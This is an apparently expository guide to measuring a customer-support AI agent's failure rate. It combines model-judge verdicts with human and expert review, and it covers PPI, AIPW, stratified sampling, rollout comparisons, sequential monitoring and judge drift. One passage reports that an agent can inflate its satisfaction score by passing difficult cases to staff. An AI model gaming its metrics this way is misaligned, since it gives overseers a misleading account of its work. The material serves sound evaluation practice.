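*PPI++* says that its intervals always improve on those from the labelled data alone, but *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only for large samples. The team has to estimate λ from the same human grades, and when there are few of them, the harm from estimating λ can outweigh the benefit of using the judge. For bell-shaped data, the method helps only if the correlation between judge and human exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2).

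Rare failures require more human grades than that rule suggests. Mani and colleagues also give an exact formula that applies to any kind of data when the correction uses cross-fitting. Cross-fitting splits the human grades in half, uses each half to choose λ for the other, and averages the two results. For the shop's judge, the break-even point under this formula is about 100 reviews. With 50 reviews, the standard error is 12% larger than with human grades alone. With 400, it is 0.77 points, close to the ideal 0.74.

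Skipping the split uses all the data at once, but it makes the usual interval too narrow. In a test on protein structure predictions with 20 labels, these intervals contained the true value 87% of the time, less often than the cross-fitted ones. Skipping the split also biases the estimate slightly, by about 0.07 points for the shop with 400 reviews and half a point with 50.

### Predictions plus weighted corrections

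The PPI formulas assume that every conversation had the same chance of review. A more general estimator drops that assumption:

θ = (1 ÷ N) × Σ [ mᵢ + (Rᵢ ÷ πᵢ) × (Yᵢ − mᵢ) ]

The sum now runs over all N conversations in the week. mᵢ is the predicted chance that conversation i succeeded, given the judge's verdict and anything else known in advance. Rᵢ is 1 if a person reviewed the conversation and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is its inclusion probability. Every conversation contributes its prediction, and each reviewed one also contributes a correction, weighted up to represent similar conversations that nobody reviewed. Statisticians call this augmented inverse-probability weighting, or AIPW.

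Suppose the shop reviews one in 68 of the conversations that the judge passed, and predicts a 99.4% chance of success for each. If a reviewer finds that one of the sampled conversations failed, the correction for that conversation is 68 × (0 − 0.994), which lowers the estimated number of successes by about 68.

If the judge's verdict is used as the prediction and every conversation is equally likely to be sampled for human grading, the method is PPI. Chen and colleagues instead predict with the success rates people found among conversations the judge passed (99.4% here) and conversations it failed (67.3%). They show that for pass-or-fail grades this is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. If a judge gives scores from 1 to 5, the predictions can come from a curve fitted to the human ratings. In their simulations, a flexible curve gave narrower intervals than a straight line when human ratings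 didn't rise evenly with the judge's.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends the same estimator and calls it doubly robust. Here the team decided at random which conversations people would read, so it knows every inclusion probability, whereas analysts in most studies with missing data have to guess why some values are missing. Because the probabilities are known, bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

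All these methods estimate what human reviewers would have found if they had read every interaction, so the corrected rate still leaves out failures that reviewers tend to miss.

### Precision against shifts between samples

With 400 random reviews and a judge that has graded the whole week, the methods compare like this for the shop:

| Method | Standard error | Equivalent number of human reviews |
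|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.50 points | about 130 |
| PPI | 1.15 points | about 220 |
| Human grades alone | 0.85 points | 400 |
| PPI++ | 0.74 points | about 530 |

Chen and colleagues proved that the three corrections always come in this order in large samples, for any judge that is imperfect but better than chance. They also tested the corrections on real Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 10% of the votes as the human-graded sample. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is most of the possible range from 0 to 1.

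The judges in that test were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and dividing by J magnifies errors most when J is small. Even the best method may not have improved on using the human votes alone. Each sample had only 41 to 49 of those votes, which by the textbook formula would give intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide.

Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan–Gladen because it can handle changes in the agent's success rate, a problem Chen and colleagues leave to future work. Teams often collect human grades once, from conversations chosen to show how the judge errs, and apply them to later traffic in which the agent succeeds more or less often. Rogan–Gladen remains correct on that traffic if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but PPI and its relatives don't, because the average difference between human and judge grades depends on how often the agent fails.

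Suppose the shop's human grades came from an old batch in which people passed 90% and the judge passed 87.5%. PPI would add the 2.5-point difference to the judge's 92.8% pass rate this week, giving a 95.3% pass rate, or 4.7% failures. PPI++ would give 6.7% failures, because it starts from the old batch's human pass rate. Rogan–Gladen would still give 2.95%.

The condition that error rates stay stable is hard to meet, though. If the old batch consisted mostly of refunds, where the judge might catch only 53% of failures, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be 4.6%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that features like length or style can change a judge's error rates, and suggest estimating the rates separately for each group of conversations. Reusing old error rates for a new version of the agent is even riskier.

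If the shop draws its human-graded sample at random from the same week's traffic that the judge graded, there can be no shift between the samples, so the shop has no reason to use the less precise Rogan–Gladen method. That method is for teams that can't get fresh human grades.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose a method for small samples in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, choosing the values that make the observed grades most likely while keeping the error rates within ranges that the human grades support. This adds a little bias but reduces noise. The mean squared error, which counts both, was up to about 9% lower than with the alternatives, and up to about 30% lower when they also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few human labels.

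### How many reviews a judge can replace

Kim turns the standard error into a planning formula. Suppose a team would need n* human reviews if it had no judge. With a judge that grades N conversations, the number of human reviews n that gives the same precision satisfies

1/n* = (1/N) × [ 1 + ((1 − π) ÷ π) × (1 − R²) ], with π = n/N

R² is the squared correlation between the human grades and the best prediction from the judge's output. It is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. Solving for n gives

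n = n* × (1 − R²) ÷ (1 − R² × n*/N)

As the judge grades more items (N), the number of human reviews needed (n) falls towards a minimum of n*(1 − R²), where n* is the number needed without the judge. In Kim's main example, n* is 200 and R² is 0.70, so the minimum is 60. If the judge grades 2,000 items, 65 human reviews are needed. If it grades only 400, about 93 are needed.

For pass-or-fail grades, R² follows from the judge's error rates:

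R² = θ(1 − θ) × J² ÷ (p(1 − p))

The shop's judge has a J of 0.75 but an R² of only 0.24. Matching the precision of 400 human reviews alone therefore takes at least 304 human reviews, however many verdicts the judge gives. With 20,000 verdicts, the shop needs 306, which saves about a quarter of the reading, or 16 hours a week.

Most of those verdicts barely improve the estimate. If the judge graded a random 2,000 conversations instead of all 20,000, the shop would need 320 reviews instead of 306, and the bill for judging with Claude Sonnet 5.5 would fall from $600 to $60.

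R² is low because failures are rare. If the same judge graded an agent that succeeds half the time, R² would be 0.58. To reach 0.70 on the shop's traffic with the same specificity, the judge would have to wrongly fail only about 3 good conversations in 1,000, instead of the current 50. A team should therefore be wary of an R² from a benchmark where agents often fail.

A correlation estimated from a small pilot can also be unreliable. A hundred random reviews would contain about three failures, and one failure more or fewer can change the correlation a great deal. Kim warns that overestimating R² leads to too few reviews, and suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

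### Choosing reviews by the judge's verdict

So far, people have read a random sample and the judge has only helped with the arithmetic. The judge can also help to decide what they read. The shop can treat the two verdicts as strata and review failed conversations at a higher rate than passed ones:

| Judge's verdict | Conversations | True failure rate | Reviews | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 18,558 | 0.6% | 274 | 68 |
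| Fail | 1,442 | 33% | 126 | 11 |

These numbers come from Neyman allocation. With 400 reviews, they give a standard error of 0.54 points, compared with 0.85 for random sampling. Random sampling would need about 990 reviews to reach 0.54, which would take roughly 98 more hours of reading.

Reviewing more of the conversations that the judge failed makes the estimate more precise because their true outcomes are less certain. A conversation that the judge passed is almost certainly a success, so most reviews of that group confirm what the shop already expected. A conversation that the judge failed could go either way, but under random sampling only 29 of the 400 reviews would be of these. Weighting those 400 reviews by the judge's verdict afterwards gives a standard error of 0.74, the same as PPI++, since both use the same information. The rest of the improvement comes from moving about 97 reviews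 from conversations the judge passed to ones it failed.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, give the general rule. The variance of the AIPW estimator, multiplied by the number of conversations, is at best

Var(m) + E[ σ² ÷ π ]

where m is the expected human grade given the judge's output, σ² is the variance that remains in the human grade once the judge's output is known, and E is an average over all conversations. The team controls only π, and for a fixed number of reviews the total is smallest when π is proportional to σ. Gao and colleagues learn σ as the grades come in and keep a minimum chance of review for every item. On Chatbot Arena data, their method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 0.10 wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative.

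Kim also tried reviewing some groups at higher rates and found much smaller savings, at most 12.9%. The two results don't conflict. Kim's groups all have the same overall variance in human grades and differ only in R². In the most extreme example, with an R² of 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, the remaining uncertainty σ is 2.1 times as large in the second. Between the shop's two verdicts, it differs by a factor of 5.9. The saving over a uniform review rate can't exceed

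1 − 4r ÷ (1 + r)²

where r is that factor. This gives 12.9% for 2.1 and 50% for 5.9. The shop gets 47%, on top of the quarter that it already saves by using the verdicts in the estimate.

Large contrasts do occur in practice. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes product labels for online shops that one model wrote and several others checked. The checking models contested 11.1% of the labels, and about 67% of those were wrong, compared with 2.4% of the rest. By the same arithmetic, Neyman allocation between the contested and uncontested labels would need about 59% fewer reviews than random sampling. Reviewers still have to check some of the uncontested labels. *SynthAVE* first estimated accuracy at 92.6% by treating every uncontested label as correct. Experts then checked 400 of them and found 12 errors, which lowered the estimate to 90.5%.

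The shop doesn't need to know the exact failure rates to divide its reviews. Splitting them evenly, 200 to each verdict, would give a standard error of 0.57 instead of 0.54. An even split is riskier when there are many strata of very different sizes. When Choi and colleagues spread 200 labels equally over levels of a model's stated confidence, the typical error was 4.6 points, compared with 2.5 when each level got labels in proportion to its size.

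Stratifying by both the judge's verdict and the type of conversation gives six strata and a standard error of 0.51. The error is barely lower overall, but this design lets the shop review extra refund conversations in the same round.

The lightly sampled stratum may yield no failures, as with a strong tilt towards refunds. In about 17% of weeks, the 274 passed conversations would include no failures. The estimate would then be about 2.4%, with a standard error that is much too small. A stratified Wilson interval helps here too, as does pooling several weeks.

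Reviews chosen by verdict also give badly wrong values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity unless the shop applies the weights. The 400 reviews would contain about 43 failures, of which the judge caught 41, so its specificity would seem to be 96%, while its sensitivity would seem to be 76%. Weighting each review by 68 or 11 brings specificity back to 80% and sensitivity back to 95%. An analyst who put the unweighted figures into the Rogan–Gladen formula would get a failure rate of about −23%.

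As with flagged conversations, the shop should mix the two strata and hide the verdicts from reviewers.

### Which method to use

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| The judge has graded the traffic, and people haven't started | Sample by verdict and weight the results |
| People have already graded a few hundred random conversations from the same traffic | PPI++ with cross-fitting |
| Failures are rare and there are fewer than about 100 random reviews | Human grades alone, with a Wilson interval |
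| The judge gives scores instead of verdicts, or inclusion probabilities vary | AIPW |
| The only human grades come from another period or a specially collected set | Rogan–Gladen for each type of conversation, if the judge's error rates are stable |
| The interval for Youden's J includes zero | Human grades alone, until the judge improves |

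## Comparing versions and checking scores during a rollout

The shop's judge had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 on the old version's transcripts. Reusing those rates for the new version would save hundreds of reviews at every rollout stage, but the new version's transcripts are different, and the judge may make more or fewer mistakes on them.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes support agents at the financial company Nubank. When the team replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 in its card-delivery agent, the answers got longer. The agent also stopped looking up customer data before replying, and started again only after the team told it to.

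### Old error rates on a new version

Suppose the judge passes 97% of successful short conversations but only 77% of successful long ones, a milder form of the length effect in AgentRewardBench. In the old version, 10% of successes are long, which gives the sensitivity of 0.95. The new version still fails 2.95% of the time, but it asks customers more questions, so 35% of its successes are long. The same judge's sensitivity therefore falls to 0.90.

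Ameur and colleagues give a formula for the resulting error in the corrected success rate:

bias = [θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t)] ÷ J₀

Here θ is the new version's true success rate, and s and t are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on its transcripts. The old rates are s₀ and t₀, and J₀ is Youden's J calculated from them. The formula comes from putting the share of the new version's conversations that the judge passes, θs + (1 − θ)(1 − t), into the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old rates, then subtracting θ.

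For the shop, the bias is 0.9705 × (−0.05) ÷ 0.75, or −6.5 percentage points. The corrected failure rate is 9.4%, more than three times the true rate, so the shop withdraws a harmless version.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to construct. Suppose another new version writes short, brisk answers, which raises the judge's sensitivity to 0.98, but fails 6% of the time:

| Version | True failure rate | Judge's sensitivity | Judge's failure rate | Corrected with old rates |
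|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2.95% | 0.95 | 7.2% | 2.95% |
| New, longer transcripts | 2.95% | 0.90 | 12.1% | 9.4% |
| New, shorter and worse | 6% | 0.98 | 6.7% | 2.2% |

The version in the bottom row would cause about 1,200 failures a week instead of 590, but it looks better than the old one both before and after correction. The correction puts two versions in the wrong order when the difference between their biases favours the worse one and exceeds the true difference between their success rates.

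### How large the error gets in tests

Ameur and colleagues tested this on a semi-synthetic benchmark with four agents. They gave the correction the judge's exact average error rates, so any bias came from applying rates from one set of transcripts to another. The largest bias was 24.5 points, and the correction never produced the right ranking in 250 runs. When people instead reviewed a random sample of each agent's transcripts, and augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) was used to combine their grades with the judge's, the largest bias was under 0.3 points.

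Real agents and judges might behave better than these simulated ones, but the paper also cites an analysis of real transcripts from AgentRewardBench. In that analysis, using error rates measured on the other agents shifted an agent's corrected success rate by amounts ranging from −18.6 to +9.7 points.

Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each kind of transcript is an obvious fix, but it takes a lot of human grading. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated transcripts into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls, and required at least five graded successes and five graded failures in each. With 4,800 human grades, the groups that met this standard covered only 80% of the new transcripts, and the average error was still 7.7 points. Reviewing a random 12% of the new transcripts gave an error of about 2 points. In the shop, where failures are rare, finding enough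 of them for each group would take even more grading.

Fiedler tested a case that closely resembles a rollout. Qwen 2.5 7B represented the version already in service and had human-checked labels, while Gemma 3 12B represented the new version and had none. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. But when the correction used the judge's error rates from Qwen's answers, the corrected estimates put Gemma 33.0 points below Qwen with one judge and 21.8 points below with another, and both 95% intervals were entirely below zero.

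Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates only divides the judge's raw difference by J, so a wrong sign stays wrong. With the first judge, a raw difference of −12.7 points became −33.0. In Fiedler's simulations, once the judge's J differed enough between the two models, the shared correction was further from the truth than the uncorrected scores.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each version, and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. In biology, the first judge's J clearly differed between the models, at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, but correcting both models' scores with the same error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two were practically tied. A clear difference in J can therefore rule out using shared error rates, but the lack of one doesn't show that sharing them is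 safe.

This check would be weak in the shop. Each sample of 400 random reviews contains only about 12 failures, so the interval for the difference in J would extend about 0.32 either way. Matching J values can also be misleading. If sensitivity fell by five points and specificity rose by five, J would stay at 0.75, but the corrected failure rate would be 9.6%. Comparing sensitivities directly is more useful, and 400 reviews per version are enough to do so to within about four points.

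Once people have read enough of the new version's conversations to check the old error rates, though, the shop can estimate the new failure rate without those rates. It can use the new reviews, provided the conversations are sampled by the judge's verdict and the results are weighted accordingly. Even if the judge's sensitivity has dropped to 0.90, 400 such reviews give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.60 points. The old rates can still help the shop plan how many conversations to read from each group.

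Uncorrected scores can also help discard weak candidates before release. Gupta and colleagues used them this way, and across their deployed variants, lower failure rates in automatic tests were associated with higher customer satisfaction. But their best variants cut the judged failure rate by 20 to 25 points. The shop is looking for differences of one or two points, which a change in the judge's accuracy could easily hide.

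### Making the comparison fair

Both versions should run in the same period. Suppose a sale raises refunds from 5% to 15% of the shop's traffic and leaves account changes at 15%. The same agent's overall failure rate would rise from 2.95% to 3.95%, so an equally good new version released that week would look one percentage point worse than the old one did the week before. As *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out, traffic can also shift during the comparison, but the shift affects both versions if they run side by side.

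Pooling results across rollout stages can bring the problem back. Suppose the new version handles 5% of conversations in an ordinary week and 50% in the sale week. Even if the two versions are identical, the pooled failure rate is 3.9% for the new one and 3.3% for the old one, because most of the new version's conversations came from the sale. The shop should compare the versions within each stage and then combine the differences.

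Software should assign customers to versions at random. If staff send the new version easy cases, or customers choose to try it, the two groups differ before the agent does anything. Netflix similarly gives new software to a tiny, randomly selected group of users first and reverts to the old version if the new one performs worse, according to *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022).

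Each conversation should count towards the version that first received it, even if the agent hands it to a person. Gupta and colleagues note that an agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing difficult cases to staff. If the shop's new version handed half of its refunds to staff, and the shop left those out of the count, the version's failure rate would fall from 2.95% to 2.7% even though its work hadn't improved.

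The shop should sample both versions by the same rules, give them the same waiting time, and hide the version labels from reviewers. If the team also reads every complaint about the new version, it should leave those extra reviews out of the comparison.

### Giving both versions the same request

Pairing makes benchmark comparisons more precise, but using it during a rollout would require both versions to answer the same requests. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes shadow traffic, a pre-release step in which the company copies live requests to the new system and records its outputs without sending them to users.

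This works for a question about opening hours but is harder for the broken blender, because the second version can't issue another refund and the customer's later messages respond to what the first version said. The shop could compare the two versions' first replies. It could also replay whole conversations with a simulated customer and a copy of the records, but those results would depend on how realistic the simulation is.

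Pairing can save a lot of grading on tasks that allow it. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses the fact that when two versions give the same answer, their scores are the same, whether the answer is right or wrong. So reviewers need to read only the cases where the versions disagree.

In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) also use a judge to choose which cases people label. A prompt scores 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. People keep labelling until they can conclude from the average score that accuracy has improved or worsened by more than a set tolerance, or has stayed within it. In simulations with 3,000 prompts, this took 23 to 159 labels when the versions agreed on 85% of the answers, but 128 to 1,535 when they never gave the same answer. Support conversations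 resemble the second case. Even in the paper's short factual answers from real systems, two versions gave identical text for at most 10% of the questions.

### Looking at the results every day

A dashboard that updates after every review makes it tempting to stop as soon as the numbers look convincing. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true success rate at one planned check, and each extra check adds another chance of missing it. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams and recomputed the interval after every interaction, up to 3,000. The intervals contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of the streams.

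Repeatedly testing whether a judge has changed can also cause false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a common method that repeats a statistical test at the 5% level after each new observation. The method raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each review, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The team can check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time. In the simulation by Ameur and colleagues, every interval in the sequence contained the true rate in 99.5% of the streams, but the intervals were wider on average than the ordinary ones.

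The shop can build such a sequence by placing imaginary bets. To test a failure rate of 5%, it starts with $1 and multiplies its money by 1.025 after each success and by 0.525 after each failure. If the true rate is 5%, the bet is fair, because 0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1. A gambler who plays only fair bets and never goes into debt has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever turning $1 into $20. So if the money reaches $20, the shop can rule out a failure rate of 5% or more. It tests other rates with other bets, and the confidence sequence contains the rates it hasn't yet ruled out.

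With no failures, this bet takes 122 reviews to reach $20, about twice the 59 needed for a single planned test. A gambler who bet more each time could also reach $20 in 59 reviews, but would lose everything at the first failure. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea within a single transcript, to decide after each step whether to stop a run that seems to be failing.

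Under Neyman allocation, each review of a conversation that the judge is sure about has a large weight, so the gambler would lose a lot of money on a surprising failure there. The bets must therefore stay small, and the check takes longer to reach a result. Zhou and colleagues found that Neyman allocation needed 9.5 times as many labels as their plan on MMLU-Pro, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Their plan sets a higher minimum chance of review where the outcome could fall further below the judge's prediction. A shop that checks continuously before approving a version should therefore read more of the conversations that the judge passed than Neyman allocation suggests.

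The guarantee in Ameur and colleagues' method also requires the agent to stay unchanged and the tasks to be drawn independently. It fails if someone edits the agent's prompt, the provider updates the underlying model, the sample mixes two versions, or a sale changes what customers ask. Gao and colleagues' similar method assumes that the mix of cases stays the same. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) advises against letting an agent change itself during a trial, and would normally treat each changed version as a new candidate. For the shop, this means starting a new sequence after every change.

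Continuous monitoring is worthwhile when measurements are immediate and cheap, as in the Netflix tests in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), where software can stop a bad release automatically. A team that gets its human grades once a week can use a simpler method. If it plans to check the results three times, it can use a 98.3% interval each time, which keeps the total chance of error at 5% or less and makes the intervals only 22% wider than 95% intervals.

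### When the judge or the rubric changes

The judged success rate may fall because the agent got worse or because the judge changed, for example when its provider updated the model or a colleague edited the prompt. To tell which happened, Li regularly has the current judge regrade some items from a fixed set that people have already graded. The agent can't affect these old items, so if their grades shift, the judge has changed.

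The fixed set has to be large enough, and regraded often enough, to detect a change in the judge. Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which raised most scores slightly. With 200 items and one regrade for every five new interactions, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 items and one regrade for every 20 interactions, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. In a separate test of the smaller set with a simulated harsher judge, the main monitor raised its alarm on the first dataset long before the regrading did, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. The data were chatbot answers and summaries, so a team working on agents would need to find its own set size and regrading rate.

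A new version of a judge model may be stricter or more lenient than the old one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several models score the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific reason for each.

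Zhang and Yang recommend running about 200 test calls before using a new judge. They advise against using the new judge if it barely distinguishes good work from bad. If it ranks the items differently from the old one, they recommend rescoring the old work or keeping the old judge. If it is only stricter or more lenient overall, they recommend adjusting its scores. Zhang and Yang set the exact thresholds partly after seeing their own data, so a team should treat them as a starting point.

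The shop's judge gives verdicts, so the shop would recalculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the fixed set and count the changed verdicts. Suppose that among 100 successful conversations, 8 verdicts change from pass to fail and 3 from fail to pass. Sensitivity falls by five points, but a split of 8 to 3 could easily be chance. With 400 successes and the same proportions, the split would be 32 to 12, which is very unlikely to be chance. Adding 100 failures to measure specificity brings the set to 500 transcripts, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 can regrade for about $15.

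A fixed set contains none of the new agent's transcripts, so it can't show how accurately the judge grades them. The shop still needs fresh reviews of each version. If it has to change judges during a stage, the new judge should regrade both versions' conversations from that stage. If it changes the rubric, people must also regrade the fixed set, because the old human grades were based on the old rubric.

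### Raise, hold or withdraw

Before the first conversation, the shop should decide how much worse the new version may be. Suppose it will accept at most two extra failures per 100 conversations, which is 400 a week at full traffic. It then calculates a 95% interval for the new version's failure rate minus the old one's:

- If the whole interval is below the limit, raise the new version's share of traffic.
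- If the whole interval is above the limit, withdraw the new version.
- If the interval contains the limit, hold the share where it is and review more conversations.

With 400 reviews of each version, sampled by verdict, the results might look like this:

| Estimated difference | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 points | −1.4 to +1.6 | Raise |
| +1.5 points | −0.2 to +3.2 | Hold |
| +4.0 points | +2.1 to +5.9 | Withdraw |

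The interval in the middle row includes zero, so a conventional test would find no significant difference, but the new version could still be three points worse. Even a version that is exactly as good as the old one but has longer transcripts would move up at the first attempt only about 70% of the time. In nearly all other cases the shop would hold it, so the schedule needs to allow time for a second round of reviews.

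*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) instead compares each score with a fixed threshold. This is quick and works well enough with many tests and large differences. But with 100 reviews and a required success rate of 95%, a version that fails 7% of the time would pass in 29% of attempts.

Refunds need their own limit. If their failure rate doubled from 12% to 24%, the overall rate would rise by only 0.6 points, well within the two-point limit. Some events, such as an agent paying one customer's refund to another, should stop a rollout without waiting for an interval. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* calls for an explicit stop condition and someone with the authority to act on it. It also recommends recording both versions, the dates, the amount of traffic, the measurements and the reason for any withdrawal.

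*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) warns that small permitted declines can add up over several releases. If three successive versions each fail 1.5 points more often than the one before, each stays within the shop's limit, but the third fails 4.5 points more often than the original. The shop can prevent this by limiting the total decline or comparing every release with the same reference version.

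## Paying for expert review in specialised fields

Any careful employee could have caught the kettle refund by comparing two order numbers. Suppose the shop now opens an online pharmacy, and its agent also handles 1,000 conversations a week about medicines. A customer asks for something to treat a sore knee and mentions taking apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The agent recommends ibuprofen, gives the right delivery date and places the order. The employee who caught the kettle refund would pass this conversation because the request, the order and the closing message all match, but a pharmacist or doctor would fail it because taking ibuprofen with apixaban raises the risk of serious bleeding.

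### Why some fields need qualified graders

In medicine, law, finance and security, an agent's work can agree with every record and still be wrong. A lawyer has to check whether a later court overruled a case the agent cites. An accountant has to check which year a payment counts as income, and a security specialist has to work out whether an attacker could get around the agent's fix.

Reviewers without specialist knowledge tend to pass mistakes an expert would catch, because the text is fluent and nothing in it looks odd to them. They may also fail good work, such as an agent's polite refusal to sell ibuprofen. Hiring more of these reviewers doesn't help, since they would all miss the same failures.

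Experts also notice what an agent leaves out. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents doctors of internal medicine, says that a doctor may need to consider several things before renewing a prescription, including new symptoms, laboratory results, other illnesses and medicines, and whether the patient takes the drug as directed. If an agent never asks about a blood test, only a reviewer who knows that the drug requires one will notice the omission.

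### What 400 expert reviews cost

When two people grade every case, the cost is

cost = hourly rate × (2 × reviews × minutes per case ÷ 60 + hours of adjudication)

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, median hourly pay in 2024 was about $21 for customer service staff, $49 for financial analysts, $60 for information security analysts and $73 for lawyers, and at least $115 for physicians. Companies also pay taxes, benefits and often an agency's fee, so the table below roughly doubles these figures. Specialists may charge much more.

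Reading times vary even more than pay. The industrial agent transcripts mentioned earlier took about 10 minutes each. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional work in 44 occupations, the graders were experienced people from each occupation and took more than an hour on average per comparison. The table assumes the two graders disagree on 10% of cases, and the person who settles a disagreement takes one and a half times as long as a grader.

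| Grader | Hourly cost | 400 cases at 10 minutes | 400 cases at one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support employee | $40 | $5,700 | $34,000 |
| Financial analyst | $100 | $14,300 | $86,000 |
| Security analyst | $120 | $17,200 | $103,000 |
| Lawyer | $145 | $20,800 | $125,000 |
| Physician | $230 | $33,000 | $198,000 |

If physicians found 12 failures in the 400 cases, the shop would have paid $33,000 to learn that the failure rate is probably between 1.7% and 5.2%. Comparing two versions of the agent would cost twice as much.

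Nearly half of that money pays for the second reading. If a second physician read only a random 30% of the cases, the total would fall to about $20,600. The shop would still see how often its physicians disagree, but each of the other 70% of the grades would depend on one physician.

### Cheaper arrangements

At these rates, it costs about $38 for a physician to read one conversation and $6.70 for a support employee to read it. The shop could have employees read all 400 conversations and refer the doubtful ones to a physician. If they refer 60, the total is about $5,000, compared with $15,300 for a physician to read all 400 once.

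The shop would miss the failures that employees don't recognise. If 12 of the 400 conversations are failures and the employees refer only 7, the shop would report a failure rate of about 1.8% instead of 3%, and nothing in the results would show the error. A physician could correct for this by reading a random 100 of the 340 conversations that nobody referred, which raises the cost to $8,800 and gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of about 1.2 points. But physicians could read 230 random conversations for the same $8,800, with a standard error of 1.1 points, so a first reader who costs a sixth as much as an expert and misses 40% of failures isn't worth having.

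It is better to divide the work by question than by conversation. Employees can check the order, the delivery date and the tone, then mark the passages with medical advice. If a physician needs only four minutes per conversation to grade those passages, a medical verdict on all 400 conversations again costs about $8,800, and the standard error falls to 0.85 points. However, an employee may fail to mark something that matters, such as the customer's remark about apixaban.

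Experts can also write a rubric and leave the grading to a model. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 physicians helped write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, about ten for each, and GPT-4.1 checked answers against them. One criterion for the sore knee might be that the agent warns against taking ibuprofen with apixaban. Because a physician has already identified the risk, the model needs little medical knowledge to check for the warning.

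The shop can't do the same for its live traffic, because nobody has written criteria for a conversation that took place this morning. It would need a general rule, such as "the agent checks for dangerous combinations of medicines". The judge can apply that rule only if it can recognise dangerous combinations, so much of the medical knowledge still has to come from the model. Paying a physician to spend 40 hours on the general rubric costs $9,200 once, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 can then grade all 1,000 conversations for about $30 a week. The rubric will still omit faults that the physician didn't foresee. Physicians also have to grade a random sample, just as people do with any other judge.

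Another option is to use experts only where the risk is high. Suppose the shop sends physicians only the conversations in which a customer mentions an illness, a pregnancy or another medicine. These are 200 of the 1,000, and they contain 18 of the week's 30 medical failures. The physicians would never see the other 12. Some would be conversations in which the customer takes apixaban but the agent never asked, so its mistake would put them in the low-risk group. Physicians should therefore read some low-risk conversations too. Reading 80 of the 800 would cost about $3,100.

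### How far judges match experts

A model judge may be good enough on one aspect of expert work and useless on another. Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared experts and language models as graders of empathic communication, and Kim cites their results as a reason to vary the amount of human review. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. Online crowd workers in the same study were less reliable than the models, which is another reason to prefer a model to an untrained person as the first reader.

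An average over the 21 dimensions would hide the ones on which the judge is nearly useless. Kim's planning formula gives the number of expert reviews that a judge could replace, if the kappas are treated as correlations, which is only roughly right. A team that would need 200 reviews without the judge would still need at least 52 on the best dimension and at least 194 on the worst.

Spending the expert budget on the wrong dimensions is expensive. In one of Kim's examples, a model judge grades 500 items in each of two groups and predicts human grades well in the first (an R² of 0.8) and poorly in the second (0.3). Having experts read 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second gives the same precision as having them read 150 and 45. At $38 a reading, the first plan costs about $3,600 and the second about $7,500.

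On HealthBench, GPT-4.1's verdicts matched physicians' about as well as physicians' verdicts matched one another. This is encouraging, but GPT-4.1 and the physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion that a physician had already written. Without such a criterion, it is harder to decide whether medical advice is safe.

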